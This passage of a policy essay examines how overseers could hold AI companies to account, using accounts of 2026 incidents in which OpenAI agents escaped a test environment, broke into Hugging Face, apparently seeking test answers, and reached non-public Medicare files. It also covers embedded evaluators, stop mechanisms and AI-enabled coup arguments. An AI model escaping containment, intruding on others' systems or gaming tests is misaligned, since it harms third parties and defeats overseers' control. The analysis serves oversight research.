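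The World Bank's Inspection Panel is a modest alternative. Since 1993, people who believe a Bank project has harmed them have been able to complain to the panel, which can investigate whether staff followed the Bank's own rules. It reports to the Bank's directors, who decide what to do. The panel lets affected people be heard without giving them a vote. As with lawsuits over secret surveillance, though, it is little use to people who cannot tell what harmed them.

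Keohane doubts that international institutions can ever be democratic by domestic standards, because they have no single public and ordinary citizens have little reason to follow what they do. He adds that courts, markets and bureaucracies hold people to account without being democratic. A joint AI project could have independent auditors and a court open to claims from outsiders, but member states would have to create both before the project had much to hide.

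The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and organised a rival satellite system, Intersputnik, with its allies. An AI project led by the United States could push China to do the same, which would leave two joint projects in a race.

### The case for vetoes

Great powers will not join a body that can give them orders against their will, and a body without them has little to oversee. The United States never joined the League of Nations, founded after the First World War, because its Senate refused to ratify the covenant. When smaller countries attacked the veto at the conference that founded the UN in 1945, the American senator Tom Connally told them they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but they would also have torn up the charter. He then tore up a copy. The US Senate later approved membership by 89 votes to 2.

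A veto also prevents a majority from ordering the UN into a war against a nuclear power. A vote to use force against Russia or the United States would be worse than the failures over North Korea and Syria.

The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons passed by 122 votes to 1 at a UN conference that the nuclear-armed states boycotted, and none of them has joined it. An AI treaty without the United States and China would similarly bind almost nobody who trains the most capable models.

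But great powers sometimes accept oversight without a veto. The United States, Russia and China all joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives none of them a veto, and they sit on the IAEA Board, where each can be outvoted. They could accept this partly because the most severe penalties still had to go through the Security Council, where they hold vetoes. A similar bargain on AI would let a majority decide when to inspect and what to publish, while leaving sanctions subject to a veto. The great powers could still block UN sanctions, but their own voters, allies and customers would know what inspectors had found.

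Even that bargain looks distant. The United States voted against the membership of a panel that has no inspection powers, and Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Chesterman argues that major changes in international institutions have needed a crisis, and he traces the IAEA to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The agency began work in 1957, twelve years after the bombings, when the Soviet Union and Britain had already built nuclear weapons.

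## How fast each channel moved after the AI incidents of summer 2026

Overseers reacted much faster to two incidents in the summer of 2026 than governments had to Hiroshima. In both, OpenAI's agents got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. An agent is an AI model that carries out a long task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. Within two weeks of OpenAI announcing the larger incident, fifteen states had written to the company, and within four months California had sued it. But by early December no court, regulator or legislature had announced a penalty for either incident.

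### The two intrusions

Agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of a supposedly isolated environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI (2026) believes they were looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI noticed something wrong only on 19 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

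OpenAI could have stopped the tests earlier. According to its technical report, there was an alert on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided that the tests could continue. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI took a compromised system offline but resumed the tests two days later.

The other incident happened earlier but took much longer to become public. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. On 19 June the agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the response through emails that the government later gave to Parliament. OpenAI's security staff had recorded the breach by 12 August but did not tell the agency that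 runs Medicare until 10 September, when they wrote to an inbox for tips from the public. Staff there noticed the message about 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

A 15-day reporting limit like California's, counted from 12 August, would have expired two weeks before OpenAI wrote.

| Date | Step | Power to penalise OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June 2026 | Agent reaches non-public Medicare files | — |
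| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | — |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | None |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI detects, traces and discloses its part | OpenAI's own step |
| By 4 August | Fifteen state attorneys general tell OpenAI to preserve evidence | Yes, by suing |
| By 12 August | OpenAI records the Medicare breach internally | OpenAI's own step |
| 18 August | OpenAI says it has paused some training for two weeks | OpenAI's own step |
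| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report; METR and Redwood publish theirs | Only what OpenAI agreed to |
| By 10 September | Senator Josh Hawley sends 16 questions | None from a letter alone |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the Australian agency | OpenAI's own step |
| 21 September | UN scientific panel publishes its brief | None |
| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models after another escape | OpenAI's own step |
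| 29 September | White House accord | Only what OpenAI agreed to |
| 30 September | Federal Trade Commission official confirms an inquiry into AI companies | Yes, through orders and lawsuits |
| By 6 October | Australian parliamentary committee questions OpenAI in Sydney | None without a new law |
| 3 November | Americans elect a new Congress | Over legislators only |
| 10 November | Australia promises an AI regulator | None until Parliament passes a law |
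| 16 November | California sues | Yes, if the court agrees |
| 16 November | OpenAI names four outside assessors | Only what OpenAI agreed to |
| January 2027 | The new Congress first sits | Yes, through laws, subpoenas and budgets |

### Who could punish OpenAI

The fastest restraint came from OpenAI, which could pause its own work and decide when to resume without asking anyone. The outside review also depended on its permission. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, published their 91-page review six weeks after the intrusion. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, which left out the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. The investigators had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and delegated much of the reading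 to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

Public officials could compel more, but they started with letters. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reported that the attorneys general told OpenAI to keep everything relating to the intrusion. Stanciuc's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (2026) recounts that Senator Hawley gave the company until 1 October to answer him and called it reckless that the tests had continued. If OpenAI had ignored him, he would have needed his colleagues' support to force an answer.

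California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent OpenAI a subpoena in October and sued on 16 November, 118 days after the company's disclosure. He accuses it of misleading the public about its safeguards and of creating a public nuisance, which California law defines as harm to a considerable number of people. He also says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, though it had publicly reported only 27 cases. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has found the same problem. That claim has some support. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure and eventually found four intrusions.

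The state wants penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by the two named defendants, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

OpenAI took in roughly that amount every nine minutes in March, when its revenue was about $2 billion a month. A court could count violations differently and reach a far larger sum. Bonta has also asked for the profits from the alleged misconduct and, more importantly, for an order that would change how OpenAI develops and tests its models. No court has yet ruled on any of this.

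Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said in September that an inquiry would consider whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* found that the agent had broken no current law and that the company was unlikely to face consequences. Federal police had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review, including compulsory incident reports and a possible offence of failing to prevent an AI system from doing harm. It plans to introduce a bill in 2027, so any new penalties will apply only to later incidents.

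The White House accord is weaker than either country's law because it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed it in September, and the companies promised internal controls and independent assessment. It had some effect, as OpenAI cited it two months later when it let in outside assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

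### Fixed dates and a moving target

Many overseers act on fixed schedules that an emergency does not change. Company accounts come out quarterly, for example, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty is reviewed every five years. A listed company must report a major event within four business days, and investors can sell its shares the same day, but OpenAI has no listed shares.

The November election came 105 days after OpenAI's disclosure only because its date was already set. If the agents had broken into Hugging Face a week after the vote, voters would have waited almost two years for their next chance to react.

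To compare these intervals with the pace of AI, researchers often use METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes about half the time. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. Several estimates from 2026 have this length doubling about every four months. METR's own table in January gave 89 days for the period since 2024, and the older trend was closer to seven months. The growth between two dates is 2 raised to the number of doublings that fit between them:

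| Interval | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day (share prices) | No real change | No real change | No real change |
| Three months (company accounts, nuclear agency's board) | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2 times |
| One year (shareholder meetings) | 3 times | 8 times | 17 times |
| Two years (congressional elections) | 11 times | 64 times | 295 times |
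| Four years (presidential elections) | 116 times | 4,096 times | 87,000 times |
| Five years (treaty reviews) | 380 times | 32,768 times | 1.5 million times |

These figures are a reason to be cautious about the trend as well as the overseers. All three doubling times come from serious attempts to measure progress, yet after five years their results differ by a factor of almost 4,000. At the four-month rate, the length of task a model can manage would grow from 16 hours now to 524,288 hours by the next treaty review, or about 262 years of full-time work for one person. Nobody has set or timed such a task. A shortage of money, chips or suitable training data could slow the trend long before then.

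METR can no longer reliably measure the longest time horizons either, and warned in May that results above 16 hours were untrustworthy with its current tasks. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models later involved in the July intrusion, and found that the time-horizon estimate depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. A longer time horizon also doesn't necessarily mean more danger, since a model that can write software for a week may still be easy to contain. The shorter intervals are a safer guide, because at any of the three rates, models will be considerably more capable at each annual meeting than at the one before.

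### Acting before the penalty arrives

Slow overseers can still influence a company that expects to face them. A chief executive who thinks a hostile Congress will arrive in January has reason to be more careful in September.

In September 2026, seven weeks before the election, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both promised to admit outside evaluators. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to Australian legislators in October and described new controls. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* adds that OpenAI and Anthropic, which could then choose whether to disclose such breaches, told the Australian parliament they would welcome a duty to report them.

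But companies made most of these changes after the incidents had embarrassed them. The election date and California's laws were already in place in June, when OpenAI's staff let the tests continue. Nobody there wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the prospect of a distant penalty could have helped only by making people more careful about warning signs they did not fully understand.

Altman also promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but before anyone could hold him to it, OpenAI announced narrower terms in November, two weeks after the election. If Bonta's count of the incidents is right, his office learned much more by asking than the public did from voluntary disclosure, although OpenAI may have needed time to check some of the cases.

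Anticipation depends on expecting that the overseer will find out and that the company will still need the overseer's goodwill at that point. The Medicare breach tested the first expectation. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, met Altman in early September, after OpenAI had recorded the breach, but the government did not formally learn of it for another week.

### Evaluators inside the companies

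An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company for an outside organisation, with access closer to an employee's than a customer's. Outside testers used to receive a finished model shortly before its release. The testing organisation Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such a test could not have caught the July intrusion, because the trouble began much earlier in development.

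Anthropic went further than OpenAI. In October it gave six METR staff company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, except to customer data and model designs. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly. By contrast, SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

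OpenAI chose four organisations. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own safety tests. METR will examine OpenAI's largest training run of one type, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo may talk substantively only with approved employees unless it involves OpenAI first, and that none of the four can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

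Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that, as a partial remedy, Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. That hints to the public that information is missing but gives them no way to get it.

Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, welcomed the METR arrangement but doubted that six people could audit an AI laboratory. Large banks have teams of resident examiners who work for a government and follow practices established over decades. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, so a company that dislikes a report could pick a more agreeable evaluator next time, though it would have to explain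 why.

### Authority to stop

The evaluators can find problems sooner, but they cannot order anyone to stop. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but the model that did most of the damage in July was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. A supervisor would need authority over training and internal tests to intervene in a case like that.

Rosenbacke and colleagues, who want such a supervisor, also ask developers to publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check it. The July intrusion shows why the comparison is useful. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days, and the outside report came 44 days after they left. A supervisor who waited for that report would have acted too late to stop them.

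Stock exchanges deal with a similar problem by suspending trading when prices fall to a preset level. An AI company could program its systems to halt any run in which an agent reaches the internet without permission. Bonta alleges that on 20 September OpenAI detected another escape within minutes but let the run continue for two more hours, until human reviewers intervened. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that there was no automatic stop. No court has tested that account yet.

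Automatic halts would also interrupt harmless work, and engineers under pressure would be tempted to loosen the trigger. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore regard a stop as only a claim until someone has used or tested it, and they want independent observers at the tests. They would start by asking companies to publish who can stop what, because a company can do that alone, and leave contracts and laws until later. Publication might embarrass a company that has no working stop, but outsiders would need a contract or a law to use a stop themselves.

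OpenAI's engineers saw unauthorised traffic in late May, about six weeks before the intrusion. A rule requiring a halt would have applied to that traffic, and someone senior would have had to decide whether to resume the work. If the rule had also required notice to an outside supervisor, OpenAI's staff could not have made that decision alone.

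## When a holder no longer needs revenue: the evidence from oil states

A company will obey an outside supervisor's order to stop only if it would lose something by disobeying. An AI holder that could pay its own bills might ignore departing customers, staff and investors, much as the Nigerian railways Hirschman described ignored lost freight. No holder is in that position today, but some governments have come close by living on oil money instead of their citizens' taxes.

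### A game of leaving and complaining

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) turns Hirschman's ideas into a game between a government and a citizen, which also fits a company and a customer. The government or company, here called the holder, has already taken something worth 1 from the citizen, perhaps by raising a tax or weakening a privacy rule. The citizen can leave, complain or accept the loss. Leaving gives the citizen E, the value of their best alternative, and accepting gives them 0. Complaining lowers their payoff by c, whether or not it works. The holder gains L if the citizen stays, because they go on paying, working or voting for it.

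If the citizens complain, the holder either returns the benefit or ignores them. If it ignores them, the citizens choose again between leaving and staying. The game can be solved by working backwards from that last choice. Citizens whose complaint fails will leave if E is above 0. In that case the holder chooses between keeping the benefit, worth 1, and keeping the citizens, worth L, so it gives in only if L is above 1. The citizens can predict this, so they complain only if they expect to win.

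With c set at 0.2, three cases come out as follows:

| Case | Citizens get by leaving | By complaining | By accepting | What happens | Holder gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E = 0.3, L = 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 | They complain and the holder gives in | 1.5 |
| E = 0.3, L = 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | They leave | 1 |
| E = −0.1, L = 1.5 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0 | They accept the loss | 2.5 |

The first two cases differ only in how much the holder needs the citizens. The citizens have the same alternative in both, but in the second the holder would rather keep what it took than keep the citizens. In the third case the holder needs them as much as in the first, but they have nowhere better to go, so it keeps both the benefit and the citizens.

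Hirschman thought that the possibility of leaving could strengthen a complaint. Clark and colleagues go further and conclude that complaints have no force when people cannot leave. That seems too strong, because people who cannot leave also have more reason to organise. Clark and colleagues agree that citizens may need to organise, but organised citizens still have leverage only if the holder needs something from them.

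The game also shows why silence is hard to interpret. In a longer version, the holder first decides whether to take the benefit, and it leaves alone anyone it needs who could go elsewhere. Those people have no need to complain, and helpless people don't complain either, since they would lose something by it and gain nothing. East Germans seemed loyal for most of the time after their government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. In May 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, giving them a way out, and they were soon protesting in Leipzig and East Berlin. The government opened the Wall that November, and observers learned that the government had depended on its citizens more than they had thought.

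### Taxes and representation

Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Donald Lien used a similar argument in 1985 to explain why English kings came to share power with Parliament. In the seventeenth century, wealth was shifting from land, which the Crown could easily count and tax, to wool, trade and finance, which owners could hide or move. Kings needed money for wars, so they had to bargain with those owners. The owners had little reason to trust a king's promise to respect their wishes if he might stop needing them later. Clark and colleagues suggest that rulers in this position accept representative institutions because these make the promise believable.

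A ruler with enough oil can avoid that bargain. Scholars of the Middle East call a government that relies largely on income from abroad a *rentier state*. Jill Crystal found that oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to their countries' merchants. Laurie Brand found that in Jordan, a fall in foreign aid and in money sent home by workers abroad led to greater pressure for political representation in the 1980s.

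Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the idea on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He found a strong association between oil exports and authoritarian rule, both inside and outside the Middle East. He estimated that fuel exports equal to about 45 per cent of national output, as in Kuwait or Nigeria, would lower a country's score on a ten-point scale of democracy by about 1.5 points.

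Ross considered three explanations. Oil-rich governments may tax people lightly and spend generously, which weakens demands for accountability. They may also spend more on their security forces, or their countries may grow rich without the social changes that usually promote democracy. He found limited support for all three. John Waterbury, a Middle East specialist, doubted the tax explanation because heavy taxation in the region had provoked revolts but not demands for democracy.

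### Whether oil really has this effect

Haber and Menaldo (2011) challenged the whole finding in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* They argued that countries that rely on oil may differ from others in ways that earlier studies had not measured. A badly governed country, for instance, might rely on oil because few other industries survive there. They therefore followed each country over time, using data that began in 1800, and found no general tendency for oil to support dictatorship. Of 53 countries that relied on natural resources, they thought only eight might have suffered politically.

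In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and agreed with them about the period before the 1970s. Most of those years offer little evidence, because only four countries produced at least $100 of oil per person in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies also took most of the profit from oil outside the West. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept less favourable terms.

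Andersen and Ross found that countries with and without significant oil moved to democracy at almost the same rate between 1940 and 1980. After 1980, countries without significant oil did so at more than twice the rate of oil countries, and at five times the rate when only countries producing at least $500 of oil per person counted as oil countries. Haber and Menaldo had pointed out that most resource-rich countries eventually became more democratic. Andersen and Ross replied that this proves little unless those countries are compared with countries without oil, which had made much more progress.

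The timing fits the argument about dependence, because oil began to protect dictators only when they started receiving the money. It isn't conclusive, because many of the oil producers were in the Middle East, where the wave of democratisation in the 1980s and 1990s had little effect, and oil may not be the only reason for that.

Latin America is the main exception. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that the region's oil-rich countries have been more democratic on average than their neighbours. Dunning's explanation is that wealthy families have less reason to fear democracy when oil revenue, instead of taxes on their property, can pay for what voters want.

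The United States, Canada, Britain and Norway stayed democratic when they grew rich from oil. Clark and colleagues note that all four already had firm democratic institutions when the money arrived, and conclude that oil income does more to keep democracy from emerging than to threaten an established one. The evidence is therefore strongest for the limited claim that oil makes existing authoritarian regimes last longer, which Ross (2013) calls robust in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*.

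### The argument applied to AI

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI could do to whole societies what oil did to rentier states. Governments and companies now invest in people's education and health partly because they need their work. If AI could do that work more cheaply, powerful institutions would lose this incentive. Drago and Laine expect companies to hire fewer junior staff first, then automate increasingly senior jobs. They want governments to prevent AI catastrophes in ways that don't concentrate power, to spread AI widely so that it makes ordinary people more productive, and to strengthen democratic institutions before people lose their economic leverage.

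In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they cannot run without human workers, consumers, artists, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, people could lose influence over all three systems without anyone seizing power. Losses in one system would make losses in another harder to reverse. For example, a company that earned most of its money from other companies' AI systems could lobby for laws that suited those AIs. Drago and Laine are mostly concerned with powerful people who stop needing everyone else, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think the powerful could lose control too.

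The comparison with oil understates the danger in one respect. Norway's oil gave its government another source of income, but the government still needed teachers, soldiers and tax officials, and most Norwegians still had jobs. AI could replace the workers as well as the taxes they pay. Strong institutions protected Norway, but similar institutions might protect a country less if the people running them were no longer needed either.

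Oil is also a poor comparison because an oil state needs little from its own people. A few thousand workers, many of them foreign, can run a large oil field. But an AI company needs advanced chips, which mostly come from a single company in Taiwan, as well as a great deal of electricity, scarce researchers and a steady flow of new money.

### Competition, property and transfers

Several companies and at least two countries are developing advanced AI, and competition between them should give people alternatives, which raises E, the value of leaving in the game. If ten companies sell similar models cheaply, a customer treated badly by one of them can switch and lose very little. But competition does not raise L, because companies will not bid for workers whom none of them needs. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to speed up the replacement of workers, since a company that keeps slower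 human staff would lose business to one that doesn't.

People who own shares, land or pensions would still have an income if nobody needed their labour. Property law already protects many people who do no work. This would mostly help those who own a lot, and the richest tenth of American households hold close to nine-tenths of the shares that households own. Owners also need courts and police that will enforce their rights. Foreign oil companies had contracts and legal title, but almost every oil-exporting government in the developing world seized their assets, because by the 1970s it no longer needed the companies on the old terms.

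Governments could also tax AI companies and share the money. Oil states show that this can make people comfortable, but Ross's account of patronage suggests that it can also make them less likely to object. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded reserve since 1982. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half of the dividend to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court upheld his decision. Walker abandoned his campaign for re-election in 2018, and voters chose Mike Dunleavy, who had promised much larger payments. People who received a similar dividend from a holder they could not vote out would be unable to respond to a cut in this way.

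Retired people in rich democracies receive generous public pensions, partly because they vote in large numbers, so governments don't look after only those whose work they need. L can include votes as well as taxes, so citizens may keep their leverage over a government as long as its leaders must win elections. Votes give people little leverage over a company, or over a government that doesn't hold free elections.

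### How much the AI companies need

The two largest independent AI developers are nothing like oil states. In the third quarter of 2026 both still spent more than they earned.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Third-quarter operating loss | $567 million | About $13.5 billion, including staff pay in shares |
| Money raised | $107.3 billion at its November listing | $122 billion in March |
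| Future needs | $895.4 billion of purchases and leases | $278 billion more than it expects to take in, 2026 to 2030 |

Anthropic's figures come from The Tech Portal, which also reports that the company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Its commitments run to 2045, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Anthropic cannot easily get out of most of this spending. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reported that an earlier draft of the prospectus gave a smaller total, about 80 per cent of which Anthropic either could not cancel or had to pay even if it used no computing.

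A rough calculation shows how long Anthropic could survive without customers. Its operating costs in the third quarter were about $17.5 billion, or $70 billion a year. If all its revenue stopped, its costs stayed the same and it raised no more money, its cash in September and the proceeds of the listing would last

($131.8 billion + $107.3 billion) ÷ $70 billion a year ≈ 3.4 years

In practice the money would probably run out sooner, because the annual cost of the computing deals grows. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that the five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers had delivered everything. Even so, two or three years is a long time in AI, and customers' departure would not force the company to stop right away.

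OpenAI depends more on investors. It expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026). Its forecast for 2026 had already risen from about $8 billion in early 2025 to $25 billion a year later, according to *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (The Decoder, 2026). *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (CNA, 2026) reports that the money raised in March would run out by 2028. Dina reports that OpenAI was still trying to close a $20 billion funding round in December and had no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. This is a very good time for investors to attach conditions, though they may prefer buying shares at a lower price to requiring stricter safety rules.

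Some suppliers that might otherwise restrain AI companies now have a strong financial reason to keep them in business. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* reports that Broadcom, which makes chips and networking equipment, may have to cover up to about $43 billion of losses if Anthropic fails to pay for equipment it leases.

### Signs that dependence is falling

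An AI company would become less dependent if its cash grew faster than its commitments, or if it began to earn most of its income from sources that no single group could cut off. Anthropic is still a long way from that. Besides its five largest customers, it relies on cloud providers' marketplaces, which Financial Express reports brought in 48 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026. The share was 11 per cent in 2023, so by this measure its dependence on a few large companies has risen.

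A company's use of computing is harder to interpret. Tom's Hardware estimates that serving customers took at most 27 per cent of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026, down from at most 44 per cent a year earlier. Most of the rest went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. For now this is spending on models that the company hopes to sell. Internal work that started to pay for itself would be a sign of independence, for example if Anthropic's AI systems designed drugs or traded shares profitably enough to cover the cost of training the next model.

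Staff may lose their leverage before customers do. OpenAI's employees were able to restore their chief executive in 2023 because the company could not continue without them. If most of a company's researchers resigned and it still trained its next model on schedule, later threats to quit would carry little weight. Outsiders could look for earlier signs, such as a company releasing models faster with fewer researchers.

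Concessions to complaints are weaker evidence that a holder depends on revenue. OpenAI revised its Pentagon contract during the 2026 boycott even though it lost little revenue, so a holder may give way to protect its reputation or because it doesn't know how many people will leave. Clark and colleagues find that when neither side in the game is sure of the other, the uncertainty can help people who have no real alternative. A holder that could use AI to predict who would actually leave might stop making such concessions.

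The best measure of how much a government depends on its citizens is probably the source of its taxes. Individual income tax and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of American federal revenue, so the federal government needs Americans to have jobs. If a few AI companies supplied most of that revenue instead, the government would have more reason to listen to them and less to listen to everyone else.

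## How a holder could disable its overseers: Peru in 1992 and the argument about AI

A government that depends heavily on other people's money can still shut down the institutions that judge it. In April 1992 Alberto Fujimori, the elected president of Peru, closed Congress and suspended the courts in one night. He could rule without legislators and judges, but he needed the army's support and foreign loans. About six weeks later, under pressure from abroad, he promised elections. Some researchers argue that AI could let a ruler or a company rule without soldiers as well.

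### Peru, April to November 1992

Fujimori took office in 1990, when inflation was 7,600 per cent, according to LatinFinance's *Fujimori on Peru* (1993). The state was also fighting Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla movement. Opposition parties had a majority in Congress and resisted parts of his economic programme. On the evening of Sunday 5 April 1992, he announced on television that he was dissolving Congress and reorganising the courts. Troops occupied Congress, the courts and the main newsrooms, and put the heads of both chambers of Congress under house arrest.

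Over the next 18 days Fujimori removed 13 Supreme Court justices, all eight members of the constitutional court and 130 other judges and prosecutors. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Report on the Situation of Human Rights in Peru* (1993) notes that one decree barred judges from challenging their dismissal in court. Soldiers also kept legislators out of their offices and away from their papers, which ended the work of congressional committees that had helped expose human rights abuses.

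The constitution made closing Congress in this way grounds for impeachment. Legislators voted to remove Fujimori and swore in his vice-president, but the army ignored them. Mauceri, in *State Reform, Coalitions, And The Neoliberal Autogolpe In Peru*, writes that the armed forces backed Fujimori and that the move was surprisingly popular. In the only poll the government let newspapers publish, 71 per cent supported closing Congress. That figure deserves some suspicion, but the US State Department's *Country Report on Human Rights Practices for 1992* also concluded that most of the public supported him.

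Foreign governments were less accommodating. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the United States suspended a $250 million-a-year aid programme the day after the coup. International lenders delayed loans to Peru, which badly needed them because it owed the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund more than $1.7 billion in overdue payments. Fujimori seems to have foreseen the problem, since the decree that dissolved Congress also confirmed all of Peru's treaties and contracts.

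On 18 May 1992, President Alberto Fujimori told the foreign ministers of the Organization of American States that Peru would elect a new congress. Human Rights Watch (1993) thought the strong early reaction from abroad had probably also persuaded him to free political leaders and take troops off the streets.

The pressure eased too soon. The World Bank approved a $400 million loan in June with American support, and by September the United States was backing another, for $221 million, from the Inter-American Development Bank. American officials had come to fear a Shining Path victory more than Fujimori's rule. Fujimori set the election rules alone, the largest parties boycotted the vote on 22 November, and his alliance won 44 of the 80 seats. The new congress could not overturn any decree he had issued since April. The lenders had obtained an election but not the return of the judges and legislators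 he had removed.

### How often self-coups succeed

Political scientists call this kind of seizure a self-coup. In *Power Grabs from the Top*, Goldsmith (2024) defines it as a rapid, illegal power grab by a sitting national leader who wants to weaken the institutions that check him. Goldsmith counted 147 between 1950 and 2022, or about two a year.

In a dataset Timoneda cites, about half of all coup attempts since 1946 failed. These are ordinary coups, in which outsiders or officers try to remove the leader. Leaders who stage self-coups, attacking their own institutions, seem to do better. Jancuk (2026), in the popular history *The Rise of the Autogolpe and Why These Inside Coups Succeed*, says that their success rate is higher, and Zhu, in a University of Essex thesis, discusses how common and how successful self-coups were in post-communist countries. A higher rate is plausible because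 a sitting president already commands the army and can go on television at any time. But any success rate will be too high if it leaves out plans that generals quietly refused to carry out.

A similar attempt in Peru failed in 2022. On 7 December President Pedro Castillo announced that he was dissolving Congress, hours before it was due to vote on removing him. The armed forces and police refused to support him, Congress removed him that afternoon, and police arrested him. Fujimori had the army's support when he made much the same announcement in 1992.

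Foreign money does not reliably help after a self-coup. In an illustrative statistical analysis, Goldsmith found that economic aid tended to make competitive elections less likely after a self-coup, although the pattern after ordinary coups was different. Peru's experience suggests that this is partly because donors lose most of their leverage once they stop withholding money.

### The argument that AI removes the need for cooperation

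In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who seizes a state needs many people to cooperate, including soldiers, police, officials and technical staff.
2. Those people can refuse, and the fear that they will refuse deters most attempts.
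3. AI may become able to do much of their work, including planning, persuasion, hacking and eventually fighting.
4. A few people may control the most capable AI, and the AI may obey them.
5. A few people could therefore seize power without the cooperation that used to be necessary.

A simple calculation shows how much the need for cooperation protects a state. Suppose a plot needs 20 people in key posts, and each will go along with it with a probability of 90 per cent. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 agree is

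0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

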